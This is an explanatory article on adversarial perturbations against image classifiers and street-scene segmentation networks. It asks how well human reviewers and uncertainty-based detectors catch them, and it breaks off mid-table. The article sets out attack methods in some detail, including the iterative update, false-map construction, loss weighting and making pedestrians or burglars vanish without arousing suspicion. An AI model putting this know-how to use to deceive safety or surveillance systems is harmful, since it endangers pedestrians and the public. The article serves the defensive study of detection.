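# Whether people notice adversarially altered images and segmentations, and how far visual inspection can serve as a defence

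## What a reviewer can inspect, and how detection is measured

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine learning model give a wrong output. The best-known examples are photographs. For instance, an attacker adds a faint pattern, called a perturbation, to a picture of a panda. A person still sees a panda, but an image classifier (a model that assigns one label to a whole picture) names a different animal. Researchers were already fooling spam filters in 2004, before today's image models existed, and nobody has found a general remedy. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, still describes mitigation as a well-known challenge and cites a history of published defences that stronger attacks later broke.

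Because software defences are this uncertain, operators often rely on people to inspect the incoming images, or the system's output, and report anything that seems wrong. How well this appears to work depends a good deal on what the reviewer is shown. It also depends on how detection is measured, and several recent studies measure it in ways that leave the effectiveness of inspection partly unresolved.

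### How a small change misleads a model

A greyscale picture of ten by ten pixels has 100 brightness values, each between 0 (black) and 255 (white). A very crude model could decide whether the picture contains a person by adding up the brightness of fifty of the pixels and subtracting the brightness of the other fifty, with a total above zero meaning "person". If the picture contains a person, and the added pixels average 133 while the subtracted pixels average 123, the total is 50 × 10 = 500 and the model correctly answers "person".

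An attacker now darkens each of the first fifty pixels by 8 steps and brightens each of the others by 8. The averages become 125 and 131, the total becomes −300, and the person disappears from the model's output. Each change is small, but because all hundred lower the total, together they reduce it by 800. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out and shift the total by about 80.

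Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general form of this argument. If a linear model has n inputs with weights of average size m, and an attacker may change every input by ε, the output can shift by ε × m × n. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even if the change to each pixel stays the same size, and an ordinary photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixels. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur. In their panda picture, a change as small as the finest step in an 8-bit image was enough to alter the classifier's answer.

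The 8 in the toy picture is an epsilon (ε), the largest change that the attacker may make to any pixel value. Some researchers, among them those behind *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), state it directly on the scale from 0 to 255; others write 8/255 and mean the same thing. A colour pixel has three such values, for red, green and blue, and the limit applies to each. For a mid-grey pixel with the value 128, brightened on a standard computer screen, the numbers come to this:

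| Change | New value | Share of the full range | Extra light from the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 129 | 0.4% | about 2% |
| 8 | 136 | 3% | about 14% |
| 20 | 148 | 8% | about 37% |

How such a change looks to a person depends on how it is spread. If every pixel goes up by 20, the photograph looks a little brighter. If neighbouring pixels go up and down by 20 at random, it looks grainy. ε doesn't capture this difference, or how many pixels change and where. In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) had people increase a change step by step until they noticed it. This was meant to find the just noticeable difference, the smallest change at which an average observer begins to see that an image differs from the original. It was 4 for adversarial noise on a panda picture and 35 for a small box of altered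 pixels in the middle of a cat picture. An ε of 8 would therefore allow some noise that people can see and exclude some boxes that they can't.

### What there is to look at

Many systems need more than one label per picture. Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel a class, such as road, car or person, and the resulting map is the predicted segmentation. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), which introduced a widely used collection of street scenes, defines 30 classes and uses 19 of them to test models.

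People usually see a segmentation map as flat coloured regions, alone or laid over the camera picture. Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, reviewed 50 publications on automated driving that printed an example map. They found no common colour scheme, though most used colours similar to those of Cityscapes. A reviewer who switches displays may have to relearn which colour means a pedestrian.

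A reviewer can inspect the image, the output, or both. An input check, which inspects only the image, can reveal traces of the alteration, such as grain in a smooth sky, a sticker on a sign, or a colour that is slightly off. It requires no knowledge of the model, but it also cannot show whether the model got the picture wrong. The reviewer also tends to lack the original. In the experiment with the panda and the cat, people could return to the unaltered picture whenever they liked, but Sen and colleagues concede that a real inspector may not have it. Without it, grain from a cheap camera and grain added by an attacker can look much alike.

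In an output check, the reviewer inspects only the predicted segmentation. This catches maps that are implausible, such as one with a strip of road in the sky or a car full of holes. A plausible map of an empty street will pass even if the real street is not empty. Attackers can aim to produce such plausible but false maps. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) call an attack inconspicuous if it does not make the people monitoring the system suspicious, which for segmentation requires a believable output as well as a subtly changed image.

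In the comparison check, a reviewer looks at whether the photograph and its segmentation map agree. If the photograph has three people on a crossing and the map has none, something is wrong, even if each looks clean alone. Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) built a software version of this check in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*. One network segments the image, a second paints a new street scene from the segmentation, and a further program compares the painted scene with the original photograph. They mainly wanted to find unexpected objects, such as cargo lying on the road, for which the segmentation network had no class. These objects disappear from the map and therefore from the repainted scene, so comparing that scene with the photograph reveals them, though the map alone gives no hint that anything is missing.

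In principle, the comparison check is the strongest of the three, because it can expose any error that the reviewer can recognise in the image. It also exposes the model's ordinary mistakes, so a mismatch is evidence of an error but not, by itself, of an attack. A thorough check is also slow. The Cityscapes annotators took more than an hour and a half per image to draw and check a full segmentation by hand, and a person watching live video will check far less thoroughly.

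Colley and colleagues provide some evidence of how people respond when a display makes it easy to compare a scene with its segmentation. They showed 41 people a ride through the German city of Ulm, once as plain video and once with a real model's flickering, imperfect segmentation laid over it. The comparison worked for one viewer, who wrote that the overlay had made them realise how bad the recognition still was. On average, though, viewers rated the car's ability to recognise things higher with the overlay than without it, so the overlay seems to have reassured more people than it alerted to errors.

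Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested similar displays on 114 people in the role of remote assistants, who help automated vehicles from a distance when they get stuck. Participants' understanding of the system and awareness of the situation did not improve with boxes around detected objects, fully coloured objects or both combined. However, the simulated detection made no mistakes, so the result is little evidence of how well people spot errors. *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* examines segmented video as a way to save bandwidth for remote operators, and reports that partly coloured scenes often serve people as well as a realistic view. That may be true for spotting hazards, but if coloured shapes replace the camera picture entirely, the operator cannot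 check the segmentation against it.

A reviewer who checks an image assumes that the model receives the same one. This assumption can fail when software resizes the image before it reaches the model. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that an attacker who knows the scaling method and the target size can tamper with the resized image.

### Counting hits and false alarms

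A reviewer's hit rate is the share of altered items that she flags, and her false alarm rate is the share of unaltered items that she wrongly flags. The gap between the two rates shows whether she can tell altered items from unaltered ones, so a hit rate alone is not enough. Suppose 10 out of 100 images are altered. A reviewer who flags all 100 has a hit rate of 100%, but her false alarm rate is also 100%, so her flags don't help identify the altered images. A reviewer who tosses a coin over each image will have a rate of about 50% on both measures.

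The third number is the prevalence, the share of all reviewed items that are altered, here 10%. It matters because many studies report plain accuracy, the share of correct answers, and accuracy mixes all three:

accuracy = prevalence × hit rate + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false alarm rate)

A reviewer who flags every image will be right as often as images are altered. In the survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged sets of 50 images. Each original appeared with four altered versions, at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8, so 40 of every 50 images were altered, and a participant who always answered "perturbed" would have scored 80%. A reviewer looking for real attacks sees altered items so rarely that most alarms may be false, even if the reviewer is good.

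The share of altered images that people flag is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) presents an attack on models that process images and text together. Participants knew they were looking for perturbations, and half of their 50 images had one. They flagged 42% of the altered images at ε = 16 and 27.4% at ε = 8. The paper concludes that 58% of the attacks at ε = 16 pass a human check, but people who flagged 42% of all images at random would produce the same figure. At ε = 8, participants flagged fewer altered images and more clean ones than at ε = 16, much as you would expect if they were guessing more.

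A second test in the same paper is harder to interpret. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, and had to pick the 20 most perturbed. They were told that exactly half were perturbed, but all 40 were. They picked images from one attack 84% of the time, from another 54%, and from the remaining two about 30%. Since everyone had to choose exactly half, these figures must average 50% whatever people can see. They therefore rank the attacks against one another but are not hit rates that would matter to an operator. The test also can't give a false alarm rate, because the set had no clean images.

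When reviewers rate their confidence on a scale, someone has to decide which ratings count as flagging an image. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing whether people can recognise altered images, has participants rate each image from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). If only −2 counts as a flag, there will be fewer hits and fewer false alarms than if −1 also counts, even though the reviewer's ability to see alterations is the same.

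### Visible, noticed, suspicious

Even a carefully measured pair of rates applies only to the question the test posed. People often confuse three questions: whether a change can be seen at all, whether someone who is not looking for it notices it, and whether it makes that person suspect anything.

Side-by-side tests make an alteration as easy as possible to notice. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw original face photographs next to altered versions and said which one was altered or whether the two were the same. They performed at chance level at ε = 4 and found the altered photograph 61% of the time at ε = 8. A change that people miss in such a test will probably also go unnoticed at an ordinary glance. People who miss a change at a glance may still find it side by side, because, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues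 (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, telling two images apart depends on how long people have and whether they are motivated to find differences.

A viewer who notices a change may not suspect an attack, and often only suspicion matters to the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops or re-films the picture so that copyright software fails to recognise it. The audience can see that the picture is odd but does not care. They looked for a realistic attack that would fail unless its changes were completely undetectable, and could not find a compelling one. Conversely, a reviewer may see nothing wrong with an image but become suspicious because the segmentation next to it is ragged.

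Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024), in *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, come closest to observing the three separately. They asked 78 people, mostly computing students, to work out why a model was so bad at telling cats from dogs. The training pictures they saw had all undergone an image-scaling attack. At full size, a picture might show a dog with odd dots scattered over it, but when shrunk it became a cat. The researchers had chosen contrasting pictures to make the dots stand out. Most participants blamed the training images, but on the grounds that the dogs looked too much like cats or that the sample was biased. Five mentioned noise in the pictures, and two said that somebody had tampered with them.

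Those counts are based on what people chose to write down, so a few more may have noticed the dots and thought them not worth mentioning. When asked afterwards, 49% said they had considered an attack, though it is hard to know how much of that is hindsight.

Kelly and colleagues then explained the attack, described the dots, and showed the same people seven pictures, three of them altered. The hit rate was now about 57% and the false alarm rate about 37%. The warned participants could therefore distinguish altered pictures from clean ones to some extent, but nearly half of the pictures they flagged were clean. Those who had just learned of the attack flagged more of both the altered and the clean pictures than those who already knew of it, which suggests that learning of it had made them more willing to flag pictures in general.

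## Pedestrians removed from a street-scene segmentation

Someone monitoring a segmentation system may see its output as well as the input images, so an attacker may have to make both look plausible. In 2017, four researchers at the German engineering company Bosch and the University of Freiburg wrote two papers about removing pedestrians from the segmentation of street scenes. In the second, they considered what it would take for a person watching the system not to notice. They didn't test this on people, but we can use their figures to reconstruct in fair detail what a viewer would have seen.

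In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) took street photographs from Cityscapes, shrank them to 1024 by 512 pixels and computed a separate perturbation for each one. They wanted the network to relabel every pedestrian pixel and leave the other labels unchanged. On photographs the network had not seen in training, perturbations with ε at about 10 hid over 85% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved the labels of over 97% of the others.

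Fischer and colleagues also tried keeping only the part of each perturbation that fell on the pedestrians. This hid fewer pedestrian pixels at small ε, but at larger values most still changed class, and the background stayed intact. A reviewer would find grain on the pedestrians' clothes but none in the sky or on the road, where it would be easier to see. The paper calls the perturbation hard to detect, based on the researchers' own look at an example.

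### What counts as inconspicuous

The definition of an inconspicuous attack given earlier comes from the second paper, where Metzen and colleagues added the qualifier "at least not under cursory investigation". The definition requires that the attacker change the input only subtly and that the output look mostly as a person would expect for the scene.

The second condition is harder to meet than it seems. Someone who has just seen three people on a crossing expects three people in the map, so even a flawless removal contradicts that expectation. Hiding pedestrians can meet the condition only if the viewer does an output check or compares the map with the photograph too hastily to count the people.

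Metzen and colleagues worked around this by defining an attack on pedestrians as maximally inconspicuous if it hides them and leaves the prediction for every other class unchanged. To measure this automatically, they counted the pedestrian pixels whose label changed after the attack and the background pixels that kept their label. "Background" here means everything except pedestrians, including cars and cyclists.

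Neither count measures how suspicious the segmentation would look to a person. A pedestrian pixel counts as hidden if it takes any other class, so replacing a pedestrian with a patch of sky at street level scores as well as replacing them with pavement. A change to 1% of the background pixels could slightly thicken the lamp posts or leave a hole in the middle of a bus.

### Drawing the false map

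Before computing a perturbation, the attacker needs a target segmentation, the false map that the network is supposed to output. The method for hiding pedestrians is the same in both papers. The attacker runs the network on the unaltered photograph and gives each pixel labelled as pedestrian the class of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel. All other pixels keep their class.

Suppose a row of seven pixels reads road, road, person, person, person, person, pavement. The first two pedestrian pixels are closer to the road and the other two are closer to the pavement, so the row becomes road, road, road, road, pavement, pavement, pavement. In a whole image, distance is measured vertically as well as horizontally, so a pedestrian standing in front of a wall is usually replaced by wall at the top and pavement at the bottom. Fischer and colleagues chose this rule to make the result look more natural.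 It can still go wrong, since removing a pedestrian beside a parked car may leave a bulge on the car, and the middle of a dense crowd takes whatever class lies at the crowd's edge.

The attacker does not know the true classes and so starts from the network's own prediction, which means the network's mistakes affect the false map. If the network failed to detect a child behind a car, the child is also missing from the false map. If it misclassified a postbox as a person, the postbox is removed along with the pedestrians.

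With the target fixed, the attacker improves the perturbation step by step. In the notation of the two papers, one step is

ξ(n+1) = Clip_ε { ξ(n) − α · sgn( ∇ₓ J( f(x + ξ(n)), y_target ) ) }

Here x is the photograph, ξ(n) is the perturbation after n steps, f is the network, and J is the loss, which grows with the distance between the network's output and the target map. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value in the photograph would increase the loss. At each step, the attacker moves every value by α = 1 in the opposite direction, and Clip_ε limits the total change to ε. Fischer and colleagues started with a perturbation of zero and took about 1.25 × ε steps for small ε, or twelve at ε = 10.

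The pixel-summing model in the previous section produced one output per picture, but a segmentation network classifies each of the half a million pixels in a picture of this size. A change that brings one pixel closer to its target class may move another further from its own. To reduce this competition, Metzen and colleagues ignored any pixel that the network already assigned to its target class with a confidence above 75%. Without this rule, the computation would use part of the small change allowed to the image to make the network more certain about those pixels, leaving less for pixels that had not yet reached their target class.

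### One pattern for every photograph

A perturbation fitted to each photograph is hard to use on live video. The Cityscapes camera took 17 frames a second, so twelve steps per frame would mean about 200 gradient calculations every second, and the attacker would have to intercept each frame before it reached the network. Metzen and colleagues therefore looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker computes once and adds to every frame. Instead of using the gradient for one photograph, they averaged the gradient over 1,700 training photographs containing pedestrians, and took 60 steps.

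They conceded that this was not yet an attack on a real car, because the attacker must still control the digital image exactly. Later papers suggested how an attacker might alter the images. Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021), in *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, pointed to vehicles that share sensor data over a wireless link. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, mentioned a semi-transparent sticker on a camera, which adds nearly the same pattern to every image.

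At ε = 10, the universal perturbation hid 92% of the pedestrian pixels on unseen photographs and preserved 86% of the background. Metzen and colleagues described noise of this strength as perceptible only on closer inspection, which can be tested with viewers (see the later section on pixel noise). A fainter pattern with ε = 2 preserved 94% of the background but hid only 34% of the pedestrian pixels. Doubling ε from 10 to 20 made the noise more conspicuous but improved each figure by only one percentage point.

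The figure of 92% also depends on a choice about what matters more. The ordinary loss treats all pixels alike, and since pedestrians cover little of a typical street scene, it mostly rewards leaving the background alone. Metzen and colleagues introduced a weight ω between 0 and 1:

loss = (1/N) × [ ω × (sum of losses over pedestrian pixels) + (1 − ω) × (sum of losses over background pixels) ]

N is the number of pixels in the image. At ω = 1 only the removal of pedestrians counts, and at ω = 0 only the preservation of the background. With no weight at all the result is the same as at ω = 0.5, because halving every loss does not alter the direction of any step. They tried five settings on unseen photographs, all at ε = 10:

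| ω | Background pixels that count as much as one pedestrian pixel | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 92% | 86% |

The researchers used the last setting for their main results and called it a reasonable trade-off. That is fair if the aim is to deceive an emergency braking system. An attacker who worries about being caught might do better with one of the middle rows, but more of each pedestrian would remain in the map. At ω = 0.99, about a sixth of the pedestrian pixels remain. The pixel counts don't show whether a braking system would respond to them.

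### Why the map looks ragged

The percentages in the table make the main attack look tidier than it is, because the two columns are percentages of areas of very different sizes. If pedestrians cover 1% of a 1024 by 512 image, they take up about 5,200 of its 524,288 pixels. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* reports an average of seven people per finely annotated image, so each person would take up about 750 pixels, an area perhaps 17 pixels wide and 44 high.

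The universal perturbation hides about 4,800 pedestrian pixels, or 92% of them. It also changes the class of about 72,700 of the 519,000 background pixels (14%), roughly fifteen for every pedestrian pixel hidden. The altered background pixels would fill a square 270 pixels on a side, in an image 512 pixels high.

Fischer and colleagues also fitted a separate perturbation to each photograph. With this method, the same image would lose at least about 4,500 pedestrian pixels, and at most 15,600 background pixels would change. That maximum is about three times the number of pixels the attacker wanted to alter, but only about a fifth of the damage done by the universal pattern.

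When 30 Cityscapes images were annotated twice by different people, the two annotations gave the same class to 96% of the pixels, or 98% after leaving out those that either annotator had marked as unclear. A change to 3% of the background is therefore close to the difference between two careful annotators, while a change to 14% is several times larger. The comparison is loose, since annotators probably disagree mostly along the edges of objects, and the counts for the attacks don't show where the changed pixels lie.

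Metzen and colleagues examined the predicted segmentation by eye. They wrote that the attack removed nearly all pedestrian pixels and left the background mostly unchanged, but that closer inspection by a human would "probably raise suspicion" because the segmentation looked "relatively inhomogeneous". This means that patches and ragged regions appear where a viewer expects an even stretch of road or wall.

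This remark is the paper's only evidence on how people would react, and it is a guess by four experts who knew what they were looking at. They ran no test with human viewers, so we don't know how often people would flag the ragged maps or wrongly flag the clean ones. The second rate matters because this network's clean maps also had plenty of faults. On unaltered photographs, it scored 64.8% on the usual measure, intersection over union (IoU), averaged over the classes. The IoU for a class is the number of pixels that have that class in both the predicted and the correct map, divided by the number that have it in at least one of them. A reviewer used to such output might attribute a few more ragged patches to the network's normal performance.

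The paper does not explain the raggedness in detail. The explanation below is inferred from its tables and from related work, and none of the researchers tested it directly.

The main cause is probably that one pattern has to work on every photograph. Pedestrians may be on the left in one picture and on the right in the next, and the pattern must be able to suppress them in either place. Where there are no pedestrians, it falls on house fronts and parked cars. Mummadi and colleagues, three of the original four researchers, later compared a universal perturbation with an image-specific one on the same image. The image-specific perturbation both added structure from the false scene and weakened real structure, such as the edges of windowsills. The universal one could only add structure, because erasing an edge requires knowing where it is, and it added that structure more strongly to compensate.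 Their attack imposed a whole false street, but the same limit should apply to removing pedestrians.

The network's architecture adds to the difficulty. Metzen and colleagues attacked a version of the architecture introduced in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014). In its basic form, each unit of the coarse output depends on a window of 404 by 404 pixels, nearly a third of the image at the size used here. Neighbouring units are 32 pixels apart, so they share about 92% of their input. The version under attack also draws on finer layers with smaller windows, but the overlap remains large. Any change that makes the network label a pedestrian as pavement therefore also feeds into its decisions about everything nearby. For this reason, Metzen and colleagues were surprised that universal perturbations for segmentation existed.

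The weight ω determines which aim takes priority when the two conflict. At ω = 0.9999, the 519,000 background pixels in the worked example cover 99% of the picture but have only about 1% of the total weight. The computation will therefore usually make a change that hides a few more pedestrian pixels, even if it spoils a stretch of façade. In the example, raising ω from 0.999 to 0.9999 hides about 210 more pedestrian pixels and spoils about 15,600 more background pixels, or 74 for each additional pedestrian pixel hidden. The first increase, from no weight to 0.9, spoils only about seven for each.

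Some parts of a wall or road are easier to mistake for something else than others. Those parts would be mislabelled first, which would produce the scattered errors that the researchers described.

A high weight does not ruin the map by itself, however, since perturbations fitted to each photograph in the same paper were close to perfect at both hiding pedestrians and preserving the background. The conflict becomes severe only when a single pattern is too constrained to do both. Metzen and colleagues had constrained theirs further by computing a square of 512 by 512 pixels and repeating it across the width of the image, because an unrestricted pattern would fit the training photographs too closely and fail on new ones. The left and right halves of the image therefore received identical changes. Smaller squares hid more pedestrians but damaged more of the background. The background also suffered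 on the training photographs, so they suspected that the pattern lacked capacity or that better optimisation could improve it.

The ragged regions in the map come from reusing one perturbation across frames, not from removing pedestrians. An attacker who can compute a new perturbation for each frame will leave a much cleaner map, and a reviewer who has learned to look for ragged regions may find none. The reviewer can then detect the attack only by comparing the map with the photograph and noticing that people are missing.

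### A street that never changes

Metzen and colleagues tried a second kind of target, in which the attacker picks one segmentation map and forces the network to output it for every image. In their example, which uses a fixed surveillance camera, an attacker could save the segmentation of a quiet scene and make the system repeat it while burglars rob a jewellery shop.

Cityscapes has no footage from fixed cameras, so the researchers tested a harder case. They took the segmentation map of one street in Mönchengladbach and looked for a universal perturbation that would make the network produce that map from photographs of other streets. In unseen photographs, the network's output matched the false map on 91% of pixels at ε = 10 and 96% at ε = 20.

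Street scenes resemble one another, with road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so some of that agreement would exist without an attack. Maag, Resner and Fischer ran attacks of this kind on newer networks in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024). Only around half of the pixels ended up with a wrong class, which they attributed to the overlap between the real and the false street. The 91% should perhaps be judged against a baseline of 50% rather than zero. The weakest perturbation that Metzen and colleagues tried, at ε = 2, reached 61%, not much above that baseline.

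On a moving camera, comparing the photograph with the segmentation map would expose this attack at once, because the photograph shows a junction with a tram and the map shows a street in Mönchengladbach. Someone watching only the map would also notice the attack after more than a moment, since the map stays the same as the car moves. A reviewer who saw only a single map could easily accept it, because a human annotator drew the target map and it looks like a plausible street.

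A fixed camera removes most of these clues. The saved map correctly shows the counter, the door and the floor, and it should stay the same from one minute to the next. Only the burglars are missing. A reviewer who compares the map with the picture may overlook their absence or take it for one of the network's ordinary misses. If she looks at the picture with any care, she will see the burglars and won't need the map. The attack is most dangerous where people look at the picture only after the software reports a person, because the attack prevents that report and so nobody looks.

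The attack's effectiveness on a real fixed camera is unknown, but the attack should be easier there than in the test with unrelated streets because most of the scene already matches the target.

The perturbation itself might also contain clues to the attack. For the fixed street, Metzen and colleagues could recognise the layout of the false scene in the noise, with horizontal and vertical edges where the map had buildings and fences. When they gave the network the noise alone, it produced a map that strongly resembled the target. They suggested that networks learn to cope with differences in contrast, which is normally useful, and that faint structures in the noise can therefore outweigh the much stronger ones in the photograph. They wrote that the original scene remained clearly dominant to a human viewer.

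### Other cities and other networks

An attacker may not know exactly where the camera will be or which network the system uses. Metzen and colleagues took the pattern computed for Cityscapes and added it, unchanged, to photographs from CamVid, an older collection filmed in Cambridge. It still hid 84.5% of the pedestrian pixels but preserved only 79.6% of the background, leaving more for a viewer to notice than on Cityscapes. In the worked example, about 106,000 background pixels would now change class, or 24 for every pedestrian pixel hidden.

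The attack worked much less well when the researchers tried their pattern for the fixed street on another network, PSPNet, a stronger segmentation network of the time. PSPNet's score against the correct maps fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but its score against the false map was only 9.5%, so its output did not show the Mönchengladbach street either. For comparison, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* reports a score of about 10% for a map that ignores the photograph and gives each position its most common class.

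The attack sabotaged the system but failed the second condition for an inconspicuous attack. The paper gives the scores without describing how the maps looked, but output this far from the real scene would be hard to miss next to the photograph. An attacker needs to know the network, or a very similar one, to avoid notice, but can disable the system with less knowledge.

The 2017 network that Metzen and colleagues attacked is now outdated. It scored 64.8% on Cityscapes, while the five networks in the study by Maag and colleagues scored between 77% and 82%. The newer networks' cleaner maps should make damage easier for a reviewer to spot. Segmentation networks are still vulnerable, however. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 76 segmentation models and found that attacks with ε = 8 made almost all of them fail completely. Research on universal attacks also continues, and *OmniPatch* (2026),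 for example, presents a patch meant to work across different types of network.

When a segmentation fails completely, the failure is usually easy to notice. Many attacks aim only to make the output as wrong as possible, and one common variant pushes each pixel towards the class that the network considers least likely. Maag and colleagues describe the resulting maps as unrealistic and completely broken. These attacks show how fragile the networks are but provide little evidence of whether a person would be deceived, because an attacker who wants to deceive people has to aim for a believable map.

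Removing pedestrians from the output of newer networks still seems to damage the background. *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) repeated the attack with ε at about 25, and the networks misclassified around 15% of all pixels, compared with 5% to 7% on clean photographs. If pedestrians cover about 1% of a scene, most of the additional errors must lie elsewhere. The paper uses the network's uncertainty to detect such attacks automatically, a method discussed in a later section.

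Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021) observed in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models* that attacks often damage the segmentation so badly that they are easy to spot. To address this, they trained a second network to produce a perturbation for each photograph, again with a limit of 10. This adapts the noise to the scene without the step-by-step computation for every frame. They also replaced the nearest-neighbour rule with a simpler one that gives each pedestrian pixel the class the segmentation network had ranked second.

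On Cityscapes, Chen and colleagues' method changed 74.7% of the pedestrian and cyclist pixels as intended and preserved 91.4% of the rest. On BDD100K, a collection of American driving footage, the figures were 66.6% and 97.1%. The method preserved more of the background than the universal pattern of 2017 but also left more of the people, and Chen and colleagues noted "residuals" where they had been. A reviewer might find a person-coloured fragment on an otherwise clean pavement just as odd as a ragged wall. A much larger perturbation network, about twice the size of the model it attacked, raised the success rate to over 96%, although the paper gives no separate background figure for this network.

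The same method could also insert people. Chen and colleagues used the outline of pedestrians from elsewhere to make the network add them to an empty part of the street, and 91.3% of the chosen pixels took the false label. Someone checking the output is unlikely to notice a well-placed false pedestrian, since viewers expect to see people on pavements. Here too, the researchers measured stealth in pixels and did not ask viewers.

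When the output shows no visible sign of an attack, a defender can try to make the attack require changes large enough to see in the input image. Mummadi and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images with the correct answers so that it learns to resist them. They repeated the attack with the Mönchengladbach street and searched for the smallest ε at which the output matched the false map on 95% of pixels. It was about 20 for an ordinary network, 62.5 after standard adversarial training, and about 112 with their own variant, which trains the network on perturbations shared by several images at once.

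At that strength, a mid-grey pixel of 128 can become nearly white or nearly black. The universal pattern dominated the photograph and visibly contained the false street, so a person could recognise the attack without looking at the map. In exchange, the network's score on clean photographs fell from 49.3% to roughly 45%. The test covered only 16 photographs, and a cleverer attacker might find a weaker pattern that works.

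The variant gave far less protection against perturbations fitted to a single image. For those, an ε of about 6 was enough to make the specially trained network output the false street scene, compared with about 11 for the network with standard adversarial training. An attacker who can tailor the noise to each frame can therefore make a fainter change to the input, as well as leaving a cleaner segmentation map.

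## Software that looks for irregular segmentations

Metzen and colleagues guessed that ragged regions in a segmentation map would make a viewer suspicious. If raggedness reliably indicates an attack, a program that measures it should be able to separate attacked images from clean ones. The results are also relevant to human reviewers, because a sign that fails for software, which doesn't get tired, is unlikely to help a person who has a second or two per map. The comparison is imperfect because most of these programs use numbers that reviewers don't see.

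### The entropy heatmap

A segmentation network computes a probability for every class at every pixel, but the segmentation map shows only the most probable class. A pixel labelled as road with 51% confidence gets the same colour as one labelled as road with 99% confidence.

Maag and colleagues use the probabilities that the map leaves out. For each pixel z of a photograph x, they compute the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes:

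E(x)_z = −(1 / log |C|) × Σ_y p(y|x)_z × log p(y|x)_z

Here |C| is the number of classes and p(y|x)_z is the probability of class y at that pixel. Dividing by log |C| scales the result from 0, when the network assigns all the probability to one class, to 1, when it assigns every class the same probability.

With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, log |C| is 2.94. If the network splits its probability evenly between road and pavement, the sum is log 2, or 0.69, and the entropy is 0.69 / 2.94 = 0.24. If it gives 99% to road and 1% to pavement, the entropy is about 0.02. A heatmap shows these values as brightness, so regions where the prediction is more uncertain appear brighter.

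Uncertainty heatmaps of clean images also have bright regions. According to *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, the network's uncertainty is usually low for the road and the cars and higher for the background, and this pattern persists when an attack removes the pedestrians from the segmentation. Heatmaps of clean and attacked images differ in degree, so a person glancing at one could easily miss the difference.

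Metzen and colleagues ignored any pixel whose confidence was above 75%, which may explain some of the extra uncertainty. A pixel with 75% confidence in one class and 25% in another has an entropy of 0.19, about ten times that of a pixel at 99%. This explanation is an inference from the entropy formula, and nobody has tested it.

### How well the detectors worked

To judge a whole image, Maag and colleagues average the entropy over all pixels, along with two simpler measures of uncertainty: the total probability of all classes except the most likely one, and the gap in probability between the two most likely classes. They also include the average probability of each class, which makes 22 numbers per image. Some of these numbers have little to do with raggedness. For example, a drop in the average probability of "person" can also count as evidence.

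The simplest detector applies a threshold to the average entropy. Two others learn what clean images look like and flag anything unusual. The last two, a logistic regression and a small neural network that receives the full heatmap, learn from both clean and attacked images. Their attacked examples all came from a single weak attack with ε = 2. The researchers left this attack out of the test, so every attack in the test was new to the detectors.

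The researchers tested the detectors on Cityscapes with five segmentation networks. Three were convolutional, like the network in the pedestrian attack, and two were transformers, a newer architecture that relates distant parts of an image more directly. Some attacks caused as many errors as possible, while others made the network output the map of a different street. Three attacks deleted a class. One was the pedestrian attack of Metzen and colleagues, another relabelled all pedestrians as road, and the third relabelled all cars as road. The last two used a separate perturbation for each photograph.

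At the best threshold, the detectors classified an average of 89.36% of images correctly across attacks and networks. For the class-deletion attacks on DeepLabv3+, one of the convolutional networks, the area under the curve was between 80 and 100. This is the percentage chance that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 50 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect.

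The detectors did well, given how little these attacks alter the map. A perturbation fitted to one photograph should leave few ragged regions, so the detectors were probably responding to uncertainty that the coloured map does not show. Their success is therefore weak evidence that a person looking at the map would do as well.

Detection was generally worse on the transformers. The attacks often changed fewer of their pixels, which left less for a detector to find.

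The average of 89.36% is also flattering, because of how the researchers chose the threshold. They tried 40 values and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy, which they could only know because they knew which images were attacked. Suppose a detector has to deal with attacks A and B, and the test has 100 clean images and 100 from each attack:

| Threshold | Clean images wrongly flagged | Caught from A | Caught from B | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
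|---|---|---|---|---|---|
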